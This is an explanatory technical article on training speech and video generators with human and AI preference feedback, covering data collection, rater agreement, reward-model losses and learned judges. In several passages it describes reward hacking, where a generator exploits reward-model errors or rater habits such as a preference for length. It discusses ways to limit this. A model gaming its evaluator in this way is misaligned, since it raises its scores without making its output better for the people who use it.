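# Replacing listeners with learned evaluators in the training of speech and video generators

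## The human feedback loop and which parts of it could be automated

A speech generator is a machine-learning model that reads a sentence aloud, often in a voice copied from a few seconds of audio. A video generator is a model that turns a written description, sometimes with a starting image, into a clip several seconds long; newer ones also produce the soundtrack. Developers first pretrain these models on a very large collection of existing recordings, then adjust them towards what people like to hear and watch. They have relied heavily on human judgment for this adjustment. People compare clips, and the developers change the generator to make more of what those people chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

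Collecting human judgments is slow and costs money. Multimodal language models, which take in sound or video as well as text, can also judge which of two clips is better, and developers have begun to use them in place of people. "Replacing human feedback" can mean several different changes, though, and it helps to understand the whole procedure before separating them.

### How a generator makes a clip

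Many speech generators treat sound as a kind of text. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. A neural codec (a compression model) turns a recording into a sequence of discrete tokens, a language model learns to predict the next token from the transcript and the earlier tokens, and the codec's decoder turns the predicted tokens back into sound. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system, Audio8-TTS, whose codec produces 21.5 frames a second. Each frame consists of ten codes, each from its own list of 4,096, so a ten-second sentence is 215 frames, or 2,150 codes. The large part of the network chooses the first code of each frame and a shallow part fills in the other nine at once, so the slow step-by-step prediction runs 215 times instead of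 2,150. Other speech generators use the noise-removal method that dominates in video.

In that method, an encoder first compresses videos in both space and time into a smaller numerical form, the latent (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Video Generation Models*). During pretraining, developers mix noise into the latents of real videos and train a network to recover the clean version (diffusion) or to predict the direction that leads from noise to data (flow matching). To make a new clip, the network starts with pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the text prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Sound can be generated the same way. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single generator that denoises a video latent and an audio latent side by side, with the two streams exchanging information in the second half of the network.

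Both designs involve chance, either in the sampling of tokens or in the initial noise, so the same prompt run twice gives two different clips. The feedback loop depends on this variation because it needs different clips to choose between.

### Why recordings are not enough

Pretraining teaches a generator to produce output like its training data, much of which nobody would ask for. Li and colleagues describe this as a gap between data likelihood and human utility. A pretrained video model tends to reproduce the average web video, with its motion blur and static scenes. It also tends to produce very small movements, because less motion means fewer visible mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 project that set out the loop in the form most later work follows, started from the same problem in text, where a model trained to imitate people also learns to imitate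 their poor writing.

Speech generators can be trained on two standard automatic measures: word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the clip, and speaker similarity, which compares the voice with the reference. When Cai and colleagues trained on both, the mean error rate over nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%, but in a blind listening study the new version earned about the same Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons) as the version before it. The rating rose substantially only after they added a third signal, a learned critic of naturalness built on an earlier listening study. Listeners apparently did not care about the drop in recognition errors, which is a fairly direct argument for training on preferences.

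### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a speech generator is asked to read the sentence "The last train left an hour ago" in a supplied voice. The generator has already gone through pretraining and usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate a smaller, cleaner set of recordings. It produces several clips. One pauses oddly after "last", another is clear but flat, and a third sounds natural and urgent.

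A rater (a listener for speech, a viewer for video) compares two clips and picks the better one or calls a tie. The two clips and the choice form a preference pair. Raters can also grade clips one at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the average of these grades is the mean opinion score (MOS). The comparative version, CMOS, averages grades of one clip against another.

Raters cannot grade everything the generator makes during training. OpenAI used a million summaries in its reinforcement learning run, and one listener would need almost 2,800 hours to hear a million ten-second clips once. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from the preference pairs to give each clip a score. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to link scores to choices. It predicts that raters will choose each of two clips with equal scores half the time, and that the wider the gap between the scores,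 the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring clip. To check a reward model, developers measure its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which it picks the same clip as the raters. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

So even the ordinary "human" feedback loop relies mainly on a machine to judge clips. Any learned model that scores or compares clips in place of a person is called an evaluator.

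The next step is to update the generator, and one widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes a group of clips for the train sentence, and the reward model scores them, say at 7, 5, 5 and 3, for an average of 5. The algorithm makes the token choices behind the first clip more probable and those behind the last clip less probable, and it leaves the probabilities for the middle two about the same. Only a clip's score relative to its group matters, so a 7 doesn't have to mean the same thing for every sentence. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional model to estimate the generator's expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average instead.

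The reward model has learned from a limited set of clips and makes errors. Training a generator to score well will exploit those errors, raising the score without making the clips better for people, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the generator drifts away from the model it started as. OpenAI varied the strength of the penalty when training models to write summaries and found that, past a certain point, further optimisation produced summaries that raters judged to be worse. The generator also learns the raters' habits, whether or not those habits are errors. OpenAI's raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed.

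Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It makes the chosen clip more probable and the rejected clip less probable, relative to the starting model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a paper on image editing, describes DPO as direct supervised learning and more efficient to train than RLHF with a separate reward model. *JoyVoice* (2025) adapts DPO to speech by generating several token sequences for one text and sorting them by whether they contain errors, which can be done without a listener. It then pairs each accurate sequence with each inaccurate one.

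Last, the developers have the old and new generators read fresh sentences, and listeners compare the results without knowing which generator produced which. If listeners prefer the new generator, it can become the starting point for another round.

### A released system that reports this stage

ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro, from December 2025, generates video and sound together. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the company fine-tuned the pretrained model on high-quality audio-video data and then applied RLHF with a reward model covering several dimensions, to improve motion, visual aesthetics and audio fidelity. Engineering work made the RLHF stage train nearly three times as fast. ByteDance does not report how many preference pairs it used or compare the generator before and after RLHF, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the final quality came from this stage.

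*Seedance 1.0* (2025), the paper on its predecessor, gives more detail. Raters chose the best and worst of several videos on one dimension at a time, and the best clip could not be inferior on the other dimensions. ByteDance then used three reward models. One, built on a vision-language model, scored basics such as matching the prompt and keeping shapes stable. Another scored motion, and the third scored aesthetics using only keyframes.

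ByteDance brought people back to evaluate the finished 1.5 pro, using experts from film production, cinematography and design. They graded videos from 1 to 5 and compared systems in pairs as good, same or bad. They noticed that several leading generators seemed to use slow motion for stability, which also made the clips duller. An evaluator that rewarded only stability would have encouraged this.

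### Three things that "replacing human feedback" can mean

**A language model labels the pairs** instead of human raters, and the rest of the loop stays the same. Researchers often call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), for instance, collects ten machine ratings per prompt, for speech and for text, to test whether they could supplement or replace human ratings. The hope is to save raters' pay and the weeks that a labelling campaign takes.

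How much automation saves depends on how close in quality the paired clips are. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on clips with sound in two pilot studies of 200 pairs each. Gemini agreed with human raters 80% of the time when one clip was clearly better. When the two clips came from the same generator and were close in quality, agreement fell to 60%, not far above guessing. The team therefore used Gemini's judgments for 4,390 easy pairs and paid for human labels on 9,146 hard ones. Automating all the judging is harder because a generator in training mostly produces close pairs like these.

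**A general judge replaces the purpose-built reward model.** A judge is a multimodal language model that takes in clips and states a verdict in text. Used this way, it scores the generator's output during training, and the developers need neither a preference dataset nor a reward model of their own. They write down the criteria instead. *MotionCoach* (2026) does this for video editing: the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B watches the source video and the edited one and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, among them physical plausibility. (The model in training there is an agent that prepares guidance for the editor; the video editor itself stays frozen.)

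A large judge has to run on every clip, and *ReWorld* (2026) warns that an off-the-shelf one can take a lot of compute to use as a live reward, and that its verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt or with artefacts in the clip. Developers can instead train the judge first. A generative reward model is a judge trained to write out its reasons and then a verdict, which serves as the reward. A teacher model is a language model whose labels or written reasons are used to train a judge. Huang and colleagues compared an untuned judge with a trained one on the same generator, LTX-2. With untuned Qwen3-Omni as the reward, an automatic score for visual quality rose from 2.25 to 2.91, but the score for motion fell from 0.70 to 0.64. With their trained judge, the scores reached 3.94 for visual quality and 1.18 for motion.

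Learned evaluators can be used outside reinforcement learning. The generator is then not trained to maximize the evaluator's score, so there is less pressure toward reward hacking, and developers save the expense of a reinforcement learning run. Zhu and colleagues use learned predictors of visual and audio quality to filter their training clips before pretraining. Li and colleagues describe GigaVideo-1, a system that uses feedback from a multimodal language model to weight each synthetic clip during fine-tuning. They also cover methods that use an evaluator to steer the generator while it makes a clip, without changing its parameters.

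A learned judge can also reduce the listening tests needed to compare systems. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that agreed with the human majority on only 65% of close speech pairs. Its combined judgments over the whole test set still ranked four speech generators in the same order as the listeners had. However, its estimated win rate was 14.6 points too low for one system and 13.4 points too high for another. Four systems are very few to draw conclusions from, but the result fits the modest role that Song and colleagues suggest, a screening step before people listen.

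Replacing human labellers and replacing the reward model are separate decisions, and published systems combine them in different ways. *ReWorld* uses models to label data offline, then trains a dedicated reward model on those labels. *GSRM* (2026), from Meta, instead uses 31,000 expert ratings to train a generative reward model for speech, which then supplies the signal for RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model to replace, but a model can still label the preference pairs. To understand a system that uses AI feedback, one therefore needs to know where the feedback enters.

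### The final acceptance test

The fourth task people do is deciding whether the new generator is better than the old one. This takes far fewer judgments than training does, so automating it saves the least work. It also serves as the check on every earlier step that has been automated.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, twenty adults made 4,000 choices among three versions of LTX-2. They chose the version trained with the VA-Judger reward 62.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a version trained on several separate automatic metrics and 10.1% for the original. But the VA-Judger version had the worst score of the three on the standard automatic measure of audio-video synchronisation, so a team that relied on that measure without human ratings would have rejected the version people liked best. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for multi-speaker speech, concludes from its own agreement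 figures that its automated judge is useful for ranking systems, but that its scores should be reported together with human validation.

In practice, the last test is already partly automated. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), which covers the successor to 1.5 pro, describes using automated pipelines to assess properties such as motion stability, and blind expert review to assess matters such as aesthetics. Evaluators also tried to tell the generator's clips from real footage, and ByteDance fed the results back into its aesthetic tuning. That is a sensible use of the data, but it means the test is no longer an independent check on that training.

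Even when people do the rating, the results depend on the prompts and criteria someone has chosen. In December 2025, ByteDance described Seedance 1.5 pro as strongly competitive on motion in a comparison that included Kling 2.6 and Veo 3.1. A few months later, on the revised benchmark in *Seedance 2.0*, it scored 2.39 out of 5 for motion in text-to-video, the lowest of the six systems tested, which included both of those rivals.

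## Collecting preferences from listeners and viewers

Before anyone rates a clip, developers have to decide which clips to compare, what to ask about them and whom to ask. Two research groups have described these decisions in detail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 99,000 pairs of speech clips for *SpeechJudge*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled 182,000 pairs of video clips for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and used them to train a reward model, VideoReward.

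### Which clips to compare

A reward model can only learn from the kinds of clips its raters saw. Liu and colleagues used 16,000 prompts and 12 video generators to make 108,000 videos, each three to six seconds long. Six of the generators were current at the time and supplied about 82% of the clips in the comparison pairs; the other six were older. The group worried that a reward model trained on earlier collections, which consisted of short, low-resolution clips, would miss fine detail and penalize glitches that newer generators no longer produce. Their own collection is also becoming outdated, since its newest generator dates from September 2024.

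Zhang and colleagues used six text-to-speech models. Four predict sound tokens one after another, one uses flow matching, and one fills in masked tokens. Each model copied a voice from a reference recording and read a sentence in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. About 70% of the references were ordinary speech. The rest were expressive, including emotional and accented speech, whispers and the voices of video-game characters.

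Liu and colleagues always compared videos from two different generators, while in about a third of the SpeechJudge pairs both clips came from the same generator. Same-generator pairs are closer to how an evaluator is used in reinforcement learning, where it has to rank several attempts by a single generator. They also tend to be harder to judge, as Huang and colleagues found with Gemini. When the clips come from different generators, a rater may be responding to a trait shared by all of one generator's output, such as cleaner sound. An evaluator that learns this preference gets little help in choosing between two clips from the same generator.

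### Scores or comparisons

Developers can ask listeners to rate samples individually, and average the ratings into a mean opinion score, or to compare samples, often on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for speech generators, recommends the comparative test for fine distinctions, where absolute scores may all fall near the top of the scale.

Absolute scores are less reliable when people use the scale differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *TuneJury*, a paper on a reward model for music, that rating scales drift between people and between sessions. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns against comparing mean opinion scores from separate tests, because the other clips in a test affect how listeners grade each one. Pairwise comparisons don't need a shared scale. They are also generally more sensitive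 and less noisy, according to Webb and Picinali (2025) in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, although differences in expertise and taste, random slips and experimental biases still affect them.

Liu and colleagues had the same annotators do both. Even when annotators gave two videos identical scores, they could still say which was slightly better. (The pairwise labels also trained the more accurate reward model.)

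Comparisons take more work as more generators are tested, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Askable Labs (2026), a research company that runs the VOICE-H listening benchmark, compared 17 speech generators and a set of human recordings on 100 English prompts. This made 153 pairs per prompt, or 15,300 comparisons, whereas grading clips singly would have required grading 1,800 clips. Scores are also good enough when the differences are large. In one experiment in *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), three rating methods put three clearly different versions of an audio codec in the same order, and the simplest method, grading single clips in a few categories, was only slightly less sensitive.

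The largest of the 2026 voice collections uses single ratings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice company Hume AI, reports 785,679 ratings of text-to-speech clips, mostly on five-point scales. Three people rated each clip without knowing which system had made it, in sessions of up to ten clips shuffled across all systems. A statistical model then corrected for each rater's tendency to be strict or lenient. This deals with much of the scale problem when the aim is to rank systems, but it can't recover a small difference between two clips that both got a 4.

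Researchers can turn old scores into preference pairs by calling the higher-scored clip the winner, but the resulting labels can be noisy. Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, did this with two speech datasets and tested several models. On one dataset, the best three models reached between 82.8% and 83.8% accuracy and made nearly the same mistakes, mostly on pairs whose scores were close. Fan and Williamson also built pairs by adding different amounts of noise to clean speech, so that they knew the right answer. When the two clips contained different sentences, the same three models' accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 90.4%. They conclude that noisy labels were hiding real differences between models. However, judging noise levels is a different task from judging general quality, so some of the wider spread may come from the change of task.

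### What to ask, and whether to allow ties

In SpeechJudge, annotators first marked whether each clip in a pair read the text correctly. They then said which clip sounded more natural, on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Zhang and colleagues told them not to let minor word errors affect the second answer, but a large gap in intelligibility still swayed the naturalness votes. The team took the majority vote on each pair and dropped the ties, which left 79,000 pairs. It then kept only pairs whose clips differed by less than 12 percentage points in word error rate, which left 44,000.

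Liu and colleagues asked three separate questions about each pair of videos:

- **Visual quality** covers what a still frame would show, such as sharpness, detail and whether the scene is plausible.
- **Motion quality** covers stability between frames, obedience to physical laws, and whether anything moves much at all.
- **Text alignment** covers how well the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

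Viewers can prefer one video on one question and the other video on the next, so a sharp but nearly motionless clip does not automatically count as better.

Music researchers have collected preferences both with and without showing annotators the prompt. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs for musicality and match to the prompt, and give a confidence rating and a written reason. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), crowdworkers judged 2,520 pairs for fidelity and musicality without seeing the prompt, so that the match could not influence their judgments.

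Much of TuneJury's training data consists of single overall votes. Its scores follow listeners' ratings of musicality fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.61) but poorly follow their ratings of how well the music matches the prompt (0.25). Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether the voters cared less about the prompt or whether prompt match is harder for a model to pick up, because a single vote does not distinguish between these explanations.

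Answers to separate questions still don't show where in the clip something went wrong. The labels that Song and colleagues used for REAL link particular stretches of audio to what a listener notices there, the quality it affects and the final choice. This seems sensible for speech, where one misplaced pause can decide a comparison.

Most of these collections allow ties. Without that option, a listener who finds two clips equal has to pick one at random, and the choice is recorded as a preference. Liu and colleagues used their ties in training, while Zhang and colleagues discarded theirs. How often people want a tie depends on the question. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), five listeners decided which of two clips was closer in emotion to a reference, with "same" as the middle of seven options. Among the 672 comparisons with a majority answer, the majority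 chose "same" in only 37.

### Paid raters

Zhang and colleagues hired 69 annotators from a professional labelling company in China, who worked for two months. Native speakers judged the Chinese clips. For English and mixed-language clips, annotators needed English at or above the level of CET-6, a test for Chinese university students. They trained with a detailed manual and were asked in the guidelines to wear headphones. Two annotators judged each pair independently, and a third judged it if they disagreed, so each pair received 2.49 annotations on average.

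The group puts the market value of this work at over 500,000 yuan, or about 70,000 US dollars. That is roughly $0.71 per pair and $0.28 per annotation. Each annotator made about 3,600 judgments. Counting only the 44,000 pairs kept after filtering, the cost is about $1.59 per pair.

Liu and colleagues also hired professionals and trained them with reference examples. Three annotators judged every pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements. With three questions per pair, that comes to about 1.6 million verdicts, not counting the 1-to-5 scores.

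Crowdworkers are not necessarily cheaper. *Same Words, Different Judgments* paid them $12 an hour to compare spoken answers from chatbots. Each trial took 136 seconds on average, so each person's judgment of a pair cost about 45 cents in wages. The same comparison in text took 79 seconds. Raters could not skip ahead on the first listen, and the answers were longer than the sentences typically used in speech synthesis tests.

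Developers can also buy ratings as a service. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), Hume AI mentions more than a million ratings collected while developing the benchmark and offers the same platform to AI companies that want preference data. Its product page advertises screening, fraud detection and performance-based pay. Hume also argues that human evaluation remains essential, which may well be right, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

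### Votes from users and public arenas

Google DeepMind collected preferences from people who were already using its music generator (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024, *MusicRL*). Users of the MusicLM demo typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. They got no instructions on what to listen for. The team kept only votes from people who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs. Cideron and colleagues argue that paid raters often come from different countries than the users and have different motives, and that the cost of hiring them usually keeps datasets below 100,000 preferences.

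Few research groups have a product with that many users. They can instead use a public arena, which offers free generation in exchange for votes. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) presents a site of the same name, where a visitor enters a prompt and hears tracks from two anonymous systems. The visitor can vote only after playing at least four seconds of each, and chooses A, B, a tie or "both bad". The site hides the length of the tracks and delivers them at the same moment, so neither length nor generation speed gives one an advantage.

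Arena votes also have problems. Music Arena rewards a decisive vote with a download of the preferred track, which gives people a reason not to call a tie. Its creators expected their visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. The number of votes has also been modest. Ma and colleagues took 2,800 battles from the site's logs up to December 2025 and kept 1,340 after removing failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes.

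It's also unclear how well the votes reflect careful listening. For TuneJury, two of the authors labelled the same 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the visitors' votes on only 19 and the other on 21. Many visitors may vote carelessly, or two researchers on the same project may share a taste that visitors don't, but 30 pairs are too few to tell.

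### How disagreement limits an evaluator

Zhang and colleagues sorted their pairs by how far the annotators agreed, counting only the direction of each vote:

| Level of agreement | All pairs | Regular speech | Expressive speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: all votes the same | 51.4% | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| Weak: two votes the same, with a tie as the odd one out, or two ties and one preference | 17.2% | 14.6% | 23.3% |
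| Weak disagreement: two for one clip, one for the other | 19.1% | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| Full disagreement: one for each clip and one tie | 12.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |

Full agreement is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a third annotator joined only after a disagreement. In nearly all of these cases, only two people gave the same answer, which will sometimes happen by chance. Agreement was lower on expressive speech, where there is more than one good way to deliver a line.

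Two randomly chosen annotators gave the same answer 50.7% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 69.0% of the time when they didn't. Excluding ties, agreement was 74.4% for regular Chinese speech and 61.7% for regular English speech. The researchers attribute this gap to their mostly Mandarin-speaking annotators.

These agreement rates limit how well any evaluator can predict an individual listener. If a share *p* of listeners prefers clip A, two random listeners will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best possible evaluator picks the majority's favourite, and matches a random listener with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If every pair split listeners in the same proportion, 69% agreement would mean an 81–19 split, and the best evaluator would be right 81% of the time. If instead everyone agreed on 38% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, no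 evaluator could beat 69%. The true limit for data like this lies between these two extremes. An evaluator can score higher on a benchmark that includes only pairs annotators agreed on, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built.

More raters per pair make the majority preference easier to identify. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the clips rather than the raters, of 0.31 for a single listener and 0.81 for the average of about nine. Many projects use three raters, for which the standard formula for averaging *k* raters, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with *r* = 0.31, gives about 0.57. These listeners were crowdworkers judging whole answers, including their content, so fewer raters may be enough when trained annotators judge only the sound. Nine annotations for every SpeechJudge pair would have cost around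 $250,000.

Noisy votes can still be useful in large numbers. The reward model in MusicRL predicted only 60% of users' choices, and Google's team agreed with the users on 60% of 156 pairs. Yet when Cideron and colleagues trained the generator on that reward model, listeners preferred the retrained generator's music to the original's in 74% of decisive comparisons. Random errors largely cancel out over 285,000 training pairs, but differences in taste don't, because the reward model learns what most voters like and loses the minority's preference.

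### Signs of bad data

The simplest way to check preference labels is to have people label the same pairs again. When three annotators relabelled the 500 test pairs in the collection by Ma and colleagues, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time on both questions. Researchers can also check individual annotators. Zhang and colleagues removed one who agreed with the others less than 30% of the time. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 7 of the 53 people in the audio group failed a check that asked them to choose between a coherent answer and a nonsensical one.

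A clip's position also affects votes. In VOICE-H, the clip on the right won 53.9% of decisive votes, even though Askable Labs had randomised the sides. Randomising keeps this bias from favouring any one system, but the affected votes still add noise to the training data.

Raters who answer consistently but respond to the wrong thing are harder to notice. Louder speech can seem more natural, so *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* advises testers to watch for volume differences. Recording quality had a similar effect in VOICE-H's English study, in which 725 people made 15,217 comparisons. Eight of the 17 generators scored above the recordings of real people, which came from online interviews, some with muffled sound, traffic or crying babies. When a rater complained about the recording quality of the human clip, that clip lost 138 times out of 180.

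The speaker's voice can also sway raters. One generator, Sonic 3.5, appeared in 80 of the 179 comparisons in which raters used words such as "breathy" or "sexy", and they disagreed about whether these qualities were good. A developer who trained on these votes might get a generator that has a more popular voice but reads sentences no better. This is less of a problem for the SpeechJudge pairs, because both clips imitate the same speaker.

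Preferences collected for text are not a safe substitute for preferences collected from listeners. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, one group read pairs of chatbot answers and another heard them spoken. The two groups preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give.

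## Training a reward model on the preferences

A reward model gives each clip a score, but most preference data contain only choices between two clips, so training has to find scores that fit those choices. Developers usually start with a pretrained multimodal language model and replace its text output with a small layer that produces the score. Liu and colleagues built VideoReward this way from Qwen2-VL-2B, a fairly small model with two billion parameters.

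### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, then

P(A preferred) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Suppose one reading of the train sentence scores 1.2 and another scores 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, the formula predicts that listeners will pick the first reading about 69% of the time, which is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49).

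The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the raters' choice. If the model gave the first clip a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37 when raters chose that clip and 1.17 when they chose the second. Each training step raises the score of the chosen clip and lowers the score of the rejected one. The strength of this push equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected clip, which is 0.31 if raters chose the first clip and 0.69 if they chose the second. The stronger push after a surprising choice helps correct the model's errors, but it also lets a mistaken vote move the scores more than a correct one.

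The loss depends only on the gap between the two clips' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a 1.2 from one reward model can't be compared with a 1.2 from another. The formula also sets no limit on the gap, so if raters always prefer one clip, the loss keeps falling as that clip's score rises further above the other's.

The main alternative is regression, which trains the model to predict the rating and penalizes the squared error. Liu and colleagues trained a regression model on their annotators' grades and a Bradley–Terry model on the annotators' comparisons. On VideoGen-RewardBench, their benchmark of 26,500 labelled pairs, the regression model picked the preferred video 70.2% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 72.6%, excluding ties. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since the comparisons recorded finer distinctions than the grades.

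For speech, *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry and regression losses on the same labels. Its dataset, MOS-Pref, turns the mean opinion scores in existing speech collections into preference pairs. Both clips in a pair come from the same collection, so no pair mixes rating standards. The 2025 preprint describes 55,333 training pairs covering natural, noisy and synthetic speech as well as singing. Qwen2-Audio reached 80.0% accuracy when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and 75.8% with the regression loss. On a collection kept out of training, the figures were 77.7% and 72.2%. A regression model has to learn how generously each group of listeners graded, which helps little with a new group.

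### Ties and noisy labels

The basic formula has no place for a tie. Liu and colleagues used an extension, the Rao–Kupper model, with a parameter θ that is greater than 1 and makes ties more likely as it grows:

P(A preferred) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + θ exp(*b*))

P(B preferred) = exp(*b*) / (exp(*b*) + θ exp(*a*))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(*a*) exp(*b*) / [(exp(*a*) + θ exp(*b*)) (exp(*b*) + θ exp(*a*))]

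They set θ to 5. The scores of 1.2 and 0.4 then give a 31% chance that the first clip wins, a 61% chance of a tie and an 8% chance that the second clip wins. A clip needs a lead of about 1.6 to win half the time. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal, at 67%, so training on a tie vote pulls the two scores together.

The main benefit was in the spacing of the scores. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model often put a large gap between videos that annotators had called equal, while the version with ties put most of these gaps near zero. When Liu and colleagues counted ties as answers, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion. Accuracy on overall preference hardly moved, going from 61.2% to 61.5%. (These figures are somewhat generous, because the scoring method picks whichever tie threshold gives the best result on the test data.)

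In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to get cleaner labels by replacing comparisons with pass/fail judgments. Annotators watched one video at a time and judged it on a single criterion, such as whether it showed deformed bodies. In a trial with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% for pass/fail labels and 55% for comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.49 for pass/fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons. The pass/fail labels were therefore more consistent, but still quite noisy. They also can't rank two videos that both pass.

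Lian and colleagues then made pairs by matching passing videos with failing ones, including videos made from different prompts. This worked about as well as pairing within a prompt, and it let them use prompts with only one video.

They also paired passing videos with each other and treated these pairs as ties. The loss for a tie is the average of the Bradley–Terry losses for the two possible choices. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.77 for scores of 1.2 and 0.4. They did not treat two failing videos as tied, since one can be much worse than the other. Liu and colleagues used ties between poor videos, which seems reasonable because their annotators had compared the videos directly.

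Without the ties, the training loss doesn't stop a reward model from giving a few passing videos very high scores for an irrelevant feature, which makes reward hacking more likely. Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. But when the team trained the generator HunyuanVideo with each version, the version with ties gave better results on two automatic measures. The score for how realistic people look was 0.900 instead of 0.869, and VideoReward's motion score was 0.33 instead of 0.17.

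In another experiment by Lian and colleagues, pairwise accuracy again did not reveal a problem with the reward model. When they added a loss that trained the model to classify videos as pass or fail, its accuracy went from 78.5% to 78.3%, but the generator's motion score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. They suggest that the cause was a smaller average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos, 2.97 instead of 3.72. That can't be the whole explanation, because their training algorithm divides each score by the spread within its group, which would cancel out a uniform shrinkage. They also suggest that the scores bunched around two values, so the small differences that a generator needs to learn from were lost. This seems more plausible to the extent that it doesn't depend on scale.

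### Where the score comes from

VideoReward produces separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. A common design reads all the scores from the last token of the input, after the model has processed both the video and the prompt. As a result, the same video can get a different visual-quality score with a different prompt.

Liu and colleagues prevented the prompt from affecting the scores for visual quality and motion by changing where the scores are read. In their model, each token can draw only on what comes before it. They placed one special token for visual quality and one for motion directly after the video, followed by the prompt and then a token for text alignment.

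The effect on accuracy was small and uneven. Accuracy without ties rose from 70.9% to 72.9% on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of two-second clips from older generators, but only from 73.4% to 73.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench. Accuracy on the visual-quality question fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.7%. The better argument for the design is that it guarantees the prompt doesn't change the visual score.

Lian and colleagues found another problem with reading a score from the last token. A model trained this way to judge how well a video matched its prompt gave many videos identical scores, which counted as errors. Its accuracy was 72% on videos like those in training and 32% on videos from other generators. Special tokens like VideoReward's raised these figures to 76% and 58%. Their own design, which gathers information from several layers of the network instead of only the last, reached 79% and 60%,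 so the special tokens alone achieved most of the improvement on videos from other generators.

### How much of a video the model sees

VideoReward samples two frames per second at a resolution of about 448 × 448 pixels, so a six-second clip becomes 12 still images. Liu and colleagues found that higher resolution and more frames generally helped. Sampling at a fixed rate also gave much better motion judgments than taking a fixed number of frames from every clip. With a fixed number, the time between frames grows with the length of the clip, so the same movement can look faster in a longer one.

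More frames do not necessarily teach a reward model to follow events in order. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one property of a video at a time. One test cut a clip into six segments and rearranged them, leaving every frame intact. People preferred the original in every pair they rated. VideoReward did best of the nine reward models on this test, preferring the original 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine did no better than chance.

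Adding frames doesn't by itself fix the problem with judging the order of events. It raised VideoReward's accuracy on this test to 66.1%, but the average gain across all eleven models tested, including two general-purpose judges, was only 1.5 points. Extra frames helped more with detecting stutter, which the team created by holding some frames for too long. VideoReward's accuracy on stutter rose from 71.6% at its usual setting to 82.3%.

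This weakness is easy to miss because existing benchmarks hardly test for it. The ranking of the nine reward models on published benchmarks did not predict their ranking on rearranged clips. On GenAI-Bench, knowing which two generators made the videos was enough to predict 74.1% of the human labels.

### Numbers or written assessments for speech

A reward model can also describe a clip before scoring it, which might help it notice more. Cao and colleagues built three kinds of speech reward model from Qwen2-Audio to find out:

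- **Scalar models** hear one clip and produce a score.
- **Semi-scalar models** first write a description of the clip's noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness, and a small layer then produces a score.
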